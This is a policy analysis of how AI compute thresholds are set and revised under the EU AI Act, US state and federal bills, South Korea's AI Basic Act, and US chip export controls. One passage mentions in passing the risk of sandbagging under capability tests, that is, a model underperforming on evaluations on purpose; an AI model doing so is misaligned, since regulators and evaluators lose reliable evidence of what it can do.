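Now suppose that the Commission wants to keep covering every model that is as capable as one trained with 10^25 operations in 2023. Better methods cut the compute needed for that capability by some factor a each year, so the threshold has to fall:

T = T0 / a^t

If the compute needed falls threefold a year:

10^25 / 3^3 ≈ 4 × 10^23 FLOP

The two answers differ by a factor of about 2,500. They are no longer hypothetical, because the legislators settled on 10^25 three years ago.

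Newer estimates put them further apart. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) that the training compute of frontier language models has grown five-fold a year since 2020. The estimates of a vary much more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three, ranging from a little under 3 to about 4. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly by ten times or more, and attributes this to better data as well as better algorithms.

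The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Its analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), estimates that the compute needed to match an earlier model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. An older, widely cited estimate is a factor of 3 a year, but it covers 2012 to 2023 and considers only the main training run. The newer estimate also includes improvements that developers add after that run, which a regulator trying to hold a capability fixed would want to include.

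| Aim | Assumed yearly change | Threshold after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only the frontier | Frontier compute grows 4.5 times | 9 × 10^26 |
| Cover only the frontier | Frontier compute grows 5 times | 1.25 × 10^27 |
| Cover a fixed capability | Compute needed falls 3 times | 4 × 10^23 |
| Cover a fixed capability | Compute needed falls 10 times | 10^22 |
| Cover a fixed capability | Compute needed falls 16 times | 2.4 × 10^21 |

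At 60 times a year, the threshold would be below 5 × 10^19 operations, which a single A100 chip could perform in about two days. That is hard to believe, which suggests that nobody should extrapolate the highest rates over several years. But even at ten times a year, the threshold would be a tenth of the Commission's rough minimum for a general-purpose model. A compute threshold cannot track a fixed capability for long, because within a few years it would have to cover many small models that nobody is worried about.

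The frontier formula is also unreliable, because a regulator relying on public information could easily be wrong about the frontier by a factor of ten. In 2023 the largest known training run was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold of 10^25 was a fifth of the frontier. The largest run in Epoch AI's data is now xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, and a fifth of that would put the threshold at 10^26. Growing the old threshold five-fold a year instead gives a number more than twelve times higher, which is above every run for which Epoch AI has an estimate. Most of the difference probably comes from secrecy, since leading developers publish very little about their training, and the real frontier is likely to be well above Grok 4.

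The Act mostly favours the rising threshold. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission says that updates are meant to keep singling out those models. The safety argument for the falling threshold is that if a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen in 2024, the release of better models in 2026 does not make it harmless. Erben and colleagues reply that the same capability can become less risky over time, because other AI systems may help defend against the danger or institutions may learn to cope with it. This is plausible for phishing emails but less so for pathogens. They admit that the relationship between capability and systemic risk is poorly understood, and they leave open whether the threshold should follow the frontier or a fixed level of capability.

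### How many models the threshold covers

The practical argument for a higher threshold is that it would cover fewer models. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates at 10^25 operations or more, and another 22 that may also be above that level. Only two have estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the figure for Claude is speculative. The newest entries date from around the middle of 2025, so today's totals must be higher.

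These counts are rough. Where Epoch AI lacks technical details, it often estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the true figure is 7.9 × 10^24, but the method gives 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly puts the model above the EU's threshold. Twelve of the 33 models have estimates no higher than 2.2 × 10^25, so correcting for an average error could put any of them below the threshold.

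Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed different compute thresholds. They projected the total compute available for AI, assumed that 30 to 40 percent of it would go into training models for release, and divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP, with a median of 81.

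They also tried a relative threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Under that threshold, the median forecast stayed nearly flat at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 35.

Their data explain the difference. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest run accounted for 90 percent of training compute, and models in the next band down, between a tenth and a hundredth of the largest, for 8.6 percent. Each model in the top band used about ten times as much compute, so the two bands must have held roughly the same number of models. A relative threshold always covers one band, while a fixed threshold covers another band each time the frontier grows tenfold, which takes about 17 months at five-fold growth a year. Each year therefore adds more covered models than the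 year before.

Neither forecast is a count of the models the AI Act will regulate. Kumar and Manning point out that some models will never reach the EU market, and that image and video generators may not qualify as general-purpose models. Firms that heavily modify someone else's model may also have duties under the Act. The dataset behind the forecast includes only notable models, so it misses some of the smaller ones. Erben and colleagues separately forecast the number of models above 10^25 for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their uncertainty ranges ran from 25 models to 2,007, so the forecast is not much use for planning a supervisory office.

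### Keeping the threshold up to date

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, because the current one covers previous-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk. Since they want the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, they also advise regulators to stop using it to track a fixed capability. When a capability spreads to models trained with less compute, they would use other tools first and lower the threshold only as a last resort. If the Commission did have to lower it, they suggest it might need to add a condition, such as a development date, to avoid covering old models.

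Erben and colleagues describe three methods for keeping the threshold current. One is an **automatic link** to the largest known training runs, for example by setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest. The threshold would adjust without a new decision, but the link ignores gains in efficiency, and developers would not know in advance whether a planned model would be covered. It would also give the leading companies some control over the threshold. If the largest known run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. A company that announced a run of 2 × 10^27 would raise the threshold to 2 × 10^26 and remove many of its smaller models from the upper tier. A company that wanted its smaller rivals to stay regulated could keep quiet about its largest run. Erben and colleagues suggest using the overall trend among frontier models, which no single firm controls, but that trend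 also depends on what firms disclose.

**Periodic review** would have the Commission reconsider the threshold at fixed intervals, using evidence from industry and technical experts. This would give it time to weigh efficiency and risk as well as scale. But developers would know the review dates and could time their training runs and disclosures around them. A firm might hold back an unusually efficient model until after a review so that the Commission does not see evidence for a lower threshold.

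The last method, **continuous assessment** by an expert body, allows the Commission to act whenever the evidence changes. Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer it, mainly because permanent staff would build up expertise that an occasional committee would not. Developers would find it less predictable, and they could try to influence it by choosing when to reveal results, including results for capabilities they don't intend to release. It also needs more staff than the other methods, and clear procedures so that outsiders can see why the threshold changed.

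In practice they recommend combining the last two, with ongoing monitoring and a formal review twice a year. Each review would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and how fast efficiency is rising. They also recommend that the Commission publish non-binding forecasts of future thresholds, so that developers can anticipate changes during a training run, which usually takes two to six months. Because nobody outside the leading companies can easily measure efficiency at the frontier, they ask whether enforcement authorities could run their own experiments.

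A twice-yearly review is hard to fit with Article 97, which gives Parliament and the Council three to six months to object after the Commission adopts a new threshold. If either used the full six months, the next review would begin just as the previous change took effect. The largest training runs would also have grown by then. If they grow five-fold a year, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run on the day of adoption would be about a fifteenth of the largest run after three months and less than a twentieth after six. To allow for this growth, the Commission could base the threshold on where it expects the frontier to be, as Erben and colleagues propose for the period between reviews.

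The Commission might also adopt a single delegated act with a timetable of increases, or with a formula that produces a new number each year. This would save time and let developers plan, but Parliament and the Council would have only one chance to object to the whole series of changes. A formula that depended on companies' announcements would also be open to challenge, because private firms would partly determine the reach of a public law. A timetable seems safer, and the Commission could correct it if the trend changed.

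### The pressure for a higher threshold

Companies were the first to ask for a change to the threshold. In the Commission's 2025 consultation on its guidelines, the industry paper *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* urged the Commission to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 before the duties began to apply in August 2025. The paper, which is in the German parliament's lobbying register, argued that 10^25 covered less capable models than the legislators had intended.

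The same paper acknowledges that a compute threshold can also miss large gains in performance that take relatively little compute. It proposes capability tests as an optional alternative for providers, who would presumably choose them when the result was favourable. It also asks the Commission to stop counting the compute used for synthetic data, and to stop adding a modifier's compute to that of the original model. On modifications, the paper makes a fair point that a firm just below the threshold might avoid a small safety update to stay there. But every change it requests to the count would reduce the number of regulated models, and none would bring in an efficient model that the threshold misses.

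By the summer of 2025, the French and German governments were also pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Epoch AI's list includes two models from the French company Mistral, at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove both and leave no model from an EU company on the list.

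Support for a revision was broader than that, however. Bertuzzi also reported that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a highly cited AI researcher who has warned prominently of the technology's dangers, favoured revising the threshold together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already lets providers rebut the presumption, so they may have wanted a more workable procedure. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law. This was probably wise, because including the threshold would have made it another item to trade in a political negotiation.

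The Commission intended to brief member states on its plans at a meeting of the AI Board on 18 September 2025, but its list of Board meetings shows none that September. The next one took place on 24 October. It is unclear what governments heard there about the threshold. The Joint Research Centre published the advice from Erben and colleagues the same month.

In February 2026, an internal Commission note set priorities for secondary legislation under the AI Act. The year's priorities included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the note moved the criteria for designating models with systemic risk down the list. It was unclear from the note whether the lower-priority items would wait until 2027.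 In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the coming months.

In July 2026, legislators amended other parts of the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus but left the 10^25 compute threshold unchanged, as the European Commission's consolidated text shows. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act since then. If it adopted one now, a new threshold would take effect around March 2027 at the earliest, unless Parliament and the Council both agreed to waive their three-month objection period.

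Because of this delay, the main recommendation is already out of date. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI projected a median of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Kumar and Manning counted roughly 30 models above 10^25 in April 2025. Raising the threshold to 10^26 today would therefore return the Commission to the workload that people were already complaining about, and would exceed the target of 10 to 20 models. Epoch AI expects more than 200 models above 10^26 by 2030.

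### What a higher threshold would leave to designation

Raising the threshold gives the Commission more work in designating models. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, 25 have a numerical compute estimate, and 23 of those are between 10^25 and 10^26. With a threshold of 10^26, the burden of proof for these 23 would move from their providers to the Commission, which would have to make a case for each model it wanted to keep in the systemic-risk category.

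Most of those 23 are old, and losing them would do little harm. Future models that reach the frontier with unusually little compute matter more. A new model with ten times the compute of DeepSeek-V3 would use 3.3 × 10^25 operations, well above the present threshold but a third of the new one. If its developer had improved its methods as much as DeepSeek did in 2024, the model could be among the best in the world, and the developer would have no duty to notify anybody.

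Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would also make gaming it more rewarding. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that reusing an existing model can cut the compute needed for a given capability by up to ten times. Under the present rule, a developer that stays at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could at best match an ordinary model trained with 9 × 10^25, less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute. Under the higher threshold, a developer could use 9 × 10^25 and at best match a model trained with 9 × 10^26, more than any training run Epoch AI has been able to estimate. The tenfold saving is an upper estimate and may not hold for the largest models, but even half of it would bring the developer close to Grok 4's level.

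The strongest argument for raising the threshold is that the Commission has few staff to evaluate models. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the threshold stays at 10^25 and Kumar and Manning's median forecasts are right, the upper tier will contain 165 models by the end of 2028, or more than four for each member of the unit. Staff who spend their time on outdated models cannot look for efficient new ones. A higher threshold could therefore help the Commission designate those new models, if it used the time saved to look for them.

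The Commission does not have to examine every model closely, which weakens that argument. Providers carry out most of the upper-tier duties, so the Commission could keep a low threshold and concentrate its own evaluations on the 10 or 20 models that matter most. Small firms would still bear the cost of complying, which is a real objection, but they can use the rebuttal procedure when their models have clearly fallen behind the most advanced ones. Simpler and faster rebuttals would free many of the same models from the upper-tier duties as a higher threshold would, and the Commission would still learn that those models exist.

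The Commission could also set two thresholds, with notification required at 10^25 and the full duties at 10^26. Developers between the two would submit their compute figures and test results, giving the AI Office the evidence it needs to decide whether to designate their models. The Commission's own suggestion of additional thresholds is similar. However, Article 52 ties the duty to notify to the same condition that places a model in the upper tier, so a separate notification threshold might require an amendment by Parliament and the Council. Without that threshold, the AI Office would still have to find those developers itself.

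If the Commission raises the threshold, it should settle the criteria for designation at the same time. In February it put the threshold review near the top of its priorities and deferred the criteria. Raising the threshold before settling the criteria would immediately remove models from the upper tier and leave the Commission without an agreed method for bringing the dangerous ones back.

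## Who may change the number in the United States and South Korea

American laws on the most capable AI models all use the same compute threshold, 10^26 operations, and none expressly lets a regulator change it. State agencies write yearly reports that may recommend a new definition, and the legislature decides whether to act. No agency can designate a model below the threshold either. In South Korea, the legislature lets the government set the threshold by presidential decree.

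Lawyers distinguish statutory definitions, which a legislature writes into an act, from regulatory definitions, which an agency usually writes under powers the legislature has given it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the two. An agency can act faster, update more often and draw on staff who know the subject. A statute is harder to pass, but it has more democratic legitimacy and is immune to some legal challenges that can defeat a regulation. The Institute notes that a legislature can also combine the two by fixing a general definition and letting an agency maintain a more detailed one. Two early American measures gave an agency a role of this kind, and neither is in force.

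### Two early attempts to let an agency decide

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models". Its general definition covered large models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The order told the Commerce Secretary to define the technical conditions under which the reporting duty applied and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary defined them, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

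No later American measure has given an agency as much discretion. "Technical conditions" need not mean compute, so the Commerce Department could have added a test for distilled models or a benchmark score. But it did not update the conditions in the almost 15 months before President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The department had proposed a reporting rule in September 2024, which kept the figure of 10^26, but had not finished it when the order was revoked.

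California's SB 1047 would have put a similar arrangement into statute. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. This fixed-capability approach needed no decision from an agency. Developers would have had to judge what a typical 10^26 model of 2024 could do, and they could have disagreed in good faith.

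After critics objected that the bill would stifle innovation, the State Assembly replaced that test with a cost floor. Under the final version, a model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. From January 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute figure, which would have stayed at 10^26 if the agency did nothing. Only the legislature could have changed the cost floor.

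This left the agency with much less power than it seemed to have. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a run of 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million in 2024. If it cost $120 million, a run of 2 × 10^25 would have cost about $24 million, so even if the agency had lowered the threshold to 10^25, the model would have been too cheap to be covered. Lowering the threshold would have added almost no models, and only raising it would have had much effect. As computing became cheaper, the cost floor would also have begun to exclude models above 10^26.

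Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his objections was that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could leave out smaller ones that were just as dangerous. The May version would have partly met that objection.

### Three state laws with one number

SecurityWeek's *How Do You Know When AI is Powerful Enough to be Dangerous?* reports that the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, and Biden's executive order both treated 10^26 as a temporary figure. Three states have since put that figure into law.

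California came first, with SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of such models must publish basic information about them and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

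The compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. This covers training split into instalments, and probably model expansion. The rule does not mention the compute used to train a teacher model, so the count for a distilled model includes only its own training.

California's Department of Technology must assess the definitions every year and recommend to the legislature whether and how to update them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria are sensible, but they favour another compute figure over a capability test, which can only be run on a finished model.

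The legislature also required that the department's recommendations aim to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which implies a threshold that rises with the largest training runs. According to the act's findings, models behind the frontier may later pose catastrophic risks too, which may require further legislation. The legislature therefore kept for itself the decision about efficient models that fall below the threshold.

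SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature. If the department recommended a new threshold on 1 January 2027 and the legislature moved at the same pace, the threshold would normally take effect in January 2028. By then, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen 2.5-fold if algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, as in the research cited earlier, and the largest training runs would have grown five-fold at the rate Epoch AI estimates.

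New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition with weaker provisions for reviewing it. New York's act, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to publish an annual report from January 2028, including "recommended updates to this article, if any". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, places a similar requirement on the state's emergency management agency from January 2029. A separate Illinois bill, *SB3312*, would have required the state's technology department to review the definitions specifically, but the act that passed does not require the emergency agency's report to mention the threshold.

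New York's office has one further power, to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". It could probably use this power to settle how developers should count compute, for example whether the total includes compute used to generate synthetic training data. The office probably could not replace 10^26 with another number, because a regulation generally cannot override a statute. New York's courts have also been strict with agencies that make policy by setting numerical limits. In 2014 the state's highest court struck down New York City's 16-ounce limit on sugary drinks because the city's health board had made a policy choice that belonged to elected legislators.

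Agencies in all three states can designate only federal laws or guidance that developers may follow in place of the state's own reporting rules. New York will also publish a list of large frontier developers that have filed a disclosure statement, which may help outsiders notice a company that should have filed and didn't. But a developer does not have to file if all its models stay below 10^26, however capable they are.

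The common definition makes compliance easier for developers, but it may make the threshold harder to change. If California alone raised its threshold, developers of models between the old and new thresholds would still have duties in New York and Illinois. If California alone lowered it, companies would complain about conflicting state rules. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any federal definition where that is consistent with the act's purposes, which gives California another reason to wait for Congress.

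### The distillation clause that New York removed

New York's original act went further than the other two. The bill as introduced, on the New York State Senate's website, covered any model made by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 added a condition that the distilled model must have cost more than $5 million in compute, according to a client alert on JD Supra. On Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimates of chip costs, $5 million bought about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the clause covered distilled models with less than a tenth of the compute in the main threshold.

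The clause applied only to large developers, which Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes as companies that had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million on such models in total. It would not have covered a start-up that distilled a rival's model for $6 million. It mainly covered large companies that trained a powerful teacher model and sold a smaller student model, which is the kind of avoidance that Pistillo and Villalobos described.

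Hochul agreed on changes with the legislature when she signed the act, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that removed the distillation clause and the cost thresholds. In her memorandum on the original bill, she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her complaint was general, but it has some merit when applied to the distillation clause. The original act defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Training data from the web now includes much AI-generated text, so a developer might have unintentionally trained partly on a frontier model's output. Legislators could have addressed this by limiting the definition to deliberate and substantial use of another model's output.

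New York's clause covering distilled models appears to have been in force for about eight days, unless another provision delayed it. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after signature. Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley.

Its removal matters less where the teacher used more than 10^26 operations and belongs to the same company. That company is still a frontier developer, and if its revenue exceeds $500 million, it must manage the risks of using the teacher internally and regularly send summaries of its assessments to the state. But it doesn't have to publish a transparency report when it releases the student. The amended act does not cover a company that distils a rival's model and has no frontier model of its own.

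### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. In 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which also sets its compute threshold at 10^26. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws. Starting in January 2028, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing and standards body in the Commerce Department, would issue yearly recommendations on updating the act's definitions. The Commerce Secretary could make rules to implement the act, including rules on which changes to a model are "substantial" or "material". This would give the Secretary some influence over how the law treats modified models, but no express power to change the threshold or designate a model.

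CAISI would be much better equipped than the state agencies to judge where the threshold belongs. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists funding of $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, authority to pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale, and the task of evaluating AI systems and monitoring progress. Under the draft, CAISI would advise on the definition, but changing it would still take an act of Congress.

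The draft would also block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for a period of three years. This would probably affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 the most. California's yearly recommendations would then be of little use for most of that time, and if Congress failed to update a threshold, it would be out of date for the whole country.

Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026, with Trahan among its cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill draws on the earlier draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). If it keeps that draft's arrangement, CAISI will only advise. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee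 this Summer*, 2026).

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed stricter rules in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. As introduced, the bill appears to let the Energy Secretary propose a different definition by rule, which would take effect only if Congress approved it. This is almost the reverse of the EU procedure, in which a new threshold takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The bill has not become law.

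### South Korea's presidential decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 imposes safety duties on the operators of AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree, which is 10^26 operations. Operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a system for responding to accidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Reaching the compute level is not enough by itself, because the ministry also considers how advanced and how risky a system is. The ministry has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

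South Korea's government can change a decree without new legislation. The ministry drafts the amendment and normally gives the public at least 40 days to comment. The cabinet then considers the amendment, and the president issues it. The first decree took effect about ten weeks after formal public notice in November 2025. The National Assembly can review a decree and tell the government that it departs from the act, but cannot block the decree.

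That is faster than the EU procedure and far faster than passing an American statute. But an amendment to the decree could only change the number or adjust the extra conditions. The act gives the government no power to designate an individual model below the number. Because Article 32 refers to cumulative training compute, the government also could not use the decree to bring in a distilled model based on its test results. It could only lower the threshold for everyone, and perhaps use the extra conditions to leave out harmless models. That would let the ministry lower the number a long way without regulating every small model above it.

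The government can raise the threshold as quickly as it can lower it. The ministry that drafts the decree is responsible for both promoting and regulating the country's AI industry, and Korean companies have an interest in keeping the number high. The main legal limit is the constitution, which allows presidential decrees only on matters that an act has delegated with a specifically defined scope. Article 32 already names the measure, so setting a number for it should easily meet that test.

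| Measure | Who may change the threshold | Can an agency designate a model? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Commerce Secretary | No express power | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047, final version | State agency, for compute but not cost | No | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Legislature, after yearly recommendations | No | In force |
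| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Legislature, after a yearly report | No | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Legislature, after a yearly report | No | Enacted; main duties start in 2027 and 2028 |
| Great American AI Act | Congress, after yearly recommendations | No | Discussion draft |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Secretary proposes, Congress approves | No | Not enacted |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | President, by decree | No | In force |

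### How far Congress can delegate the number

Congress could give a federal agency the kind of power that South Korea's government has, but the statute would need to contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Without one, it would violate the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from handing its legislative power to an agency. The Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935.

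Several justices have wanted a stricter test. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that Congress must make the relevant policy decisions itself and leave agencies only to fill in the details. The Court did not adopt such a test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a challenge to the charges that fund telephone and internet service for rural and poor Americans. The challengers argued that Congress should have set a numerical limit on how much the Federal Communications Commission could raise. The Court rejected the argument six to three because the statute made the general policy and its boundaries clear enough. By that reasoning, Congress does not have to put a figure in an AI statute if it explains what the threshold is for.

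In the same case, a private company calculated the size of the charges. The Court accepted this because the company only advised the Commission, which kept the final decision. An agency could therefore use a threshold proposed by an outside technical body, as long as the agency made the decision itself.

The major questions doctrine is a bigger obstacle. It requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before deciding a matter of great economic or political significance, and the Supreme Court first named it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of an agency that has a general power to set the "technical conditions" for regulating frontier models and uses a compute threshold for ten years. Developers then find a way to build highly capable models with little compute, and the agency adds a capability test to cover them. A sceptical court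 might hold that Congress never clearly authorised this expansion. An agency would therefore face less legal risk in adjusting the number than in changing the type of test, even though a different test may be needed to cover efficient and distilled models.

In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court also ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Institute illustrates the change with a dispute about small electric motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined them as motors between 0.25 and 3 horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower wasn't small. A court found the statute ambiguous and upheld the department's definition because it was reasonable. Today a court would be more likely to decide for itself which reading was better. If Congress regulated "frontier models" without saying who defines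 the term, developers could challenge any number an agency chose in the same way.

Congress can avoid most of this trouble by expressly authorising an agency to define the term. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) cites a precedent in pesticide law, which defines a "pest" to include any organism the head of the Environmental Protection Agency declares to be one. A statute could similarly define frontier models to include any model the Commerce Secretary declares to be one. It should also set criteria for the Secretary, since an unguided power to pick out individual companies' products would invite a challenge.

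However, Congress could not copy the EU's procedure for stopping a change, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber cannot veto an agency's decision on its own. To overturn a new threshold, both chambers would have to pass a measure and send it to the president, who could veto it. Otherwise, Congress would have to require its own approval in advance, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill appears to do.

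Even with clear authority, a federal agency can be slow. It normally has to publish a proposal, take comments, respond to them and then wait at least 30 days before a rule takes effect. Van Arsdale and Frazier report estimates that making a rule takes between six months and more than four years, with averages of 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration. If efficiency doubles every nine months, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of four in 1.5 years and about 25 in 3.5 years. A minor update might go faster, but a new threshold would probably also need a White House review, which typically adds several months.

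An agency can skip some of these steps for good cause. Courts accepted this for weekly limits on the volume of farm produce, because the agency could not predict the market a month ahead. Congress could also set a deadline for each update, or let a new threshold take effect before the agency collects comments. If Congress does neither, letting an agency change the threshold may be little faster than legislation.

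### Who should keep the number

Legislators have a poor record of covering capable models that use little compute. California's Assembly dropped SB 1047's capability test under pressure from critics, and New York's legislature dropped distilled models from the RAISE Act. An agency could give way to similar pressure, but unlike a legislature, a federal agency would have to explain its decision publicly, and a court could overturn it if the reasons were bad.

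But a threshold in a statute is much harder to abolish. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, whereas repealing SB 53 would take a vote of California's legislature. Developers planning a training run also benefit from a number that officials cannot change at short notice. Legislators should decide whether the threshold follows the frontier or a fixed level of capability, because that choice determines which companies and risks the law covers.

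Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, wants Congress to direct CAISI to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. She argues that 10^26 has no strong technical basis, and that a threshold meant for a handful of models will soon cover hundreds, while distilled and reasoning models may escape it. The growth in covered models is less serious than it sounds, because the $500 million revenue test already exempts small companies from the strictest duties. She is right that distilled and reasoning models may escape the threshold, and a new compute figure would not fix that.

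Her proposal has the usual drawbacks of a capability test, uncertainty before training and the risk of sandbagging. She also wants CAISI to consult the private sector, which has much of the expertise but also an interest in a narrow definition. It is unclear whether CAISI's definition would bind anyone directly. An agency that referred to it in a regulation would have to name a particular version and issue another rule to adopt each update. Van Arsdale and Frazier note that Congress can avoid this by referring to future versions in the statute itself, as it did when it defined drugs by reference to the *United States Pharmacopoeia*.

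Splitting the work between Congress and the Commerce Department seems better than giving all of it to either. Congress could decide what the threshold should track, keep compute as the first test, and expressly allow the Commerce Secretary to add tests for distilled and other efficient models. CAISI would propose the figures each year, and the Secretary would have to adopt them or publish reasons for refusing within a fixed time. This would force the Secretary to decide, though it would not keep politics out of the decision, because the Secretary is a political appointee. If the Secretary missed the deadline, CAISI's figure could take effect provisionally, though a court might ask whether Congress had clearly given CAISI that authority.

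CAISI would also need access to models below the threshold. Under the Great American AI Act draft, CAISI's testing programme for foundation models is voluntary, and the independent auditors CAISI licenses would inspect only large developers that have a model above 10^26 operations. A developer whose largest model used 9 × 10^25 operations could decline to take part, and CAISI would have to judge the model from public results and whatever access it could buy.

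## US chip export controls and chips designed to fit them

The US Commerce Department has far more power over AI chips than any American agency has over AI models. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can change the technical limits above which a chip needs an export licence, and it can require a licence for a particular chip that falls below them. The bureau has used both powers against chips that Nvidia designed to fit just inside the limits so that it could sell them in China.

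The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also lets the Bureau issue rules without the proposal and comment period that slow most federal rules, and it prevents companies from challenging those rules in court under the usual statute. When some companies asked for more notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that a six-month delay to its first chip rule would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for supercomputers.

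### The 2022 limits and the A800

The controls began with a letter. On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China. The same applied to any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 both in peak performance and in how fast it exchanged data with other chips. On 7 October the Bureau replaced this description with a general rule. A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions together:

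- a processing performance of at least 4,800, which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on
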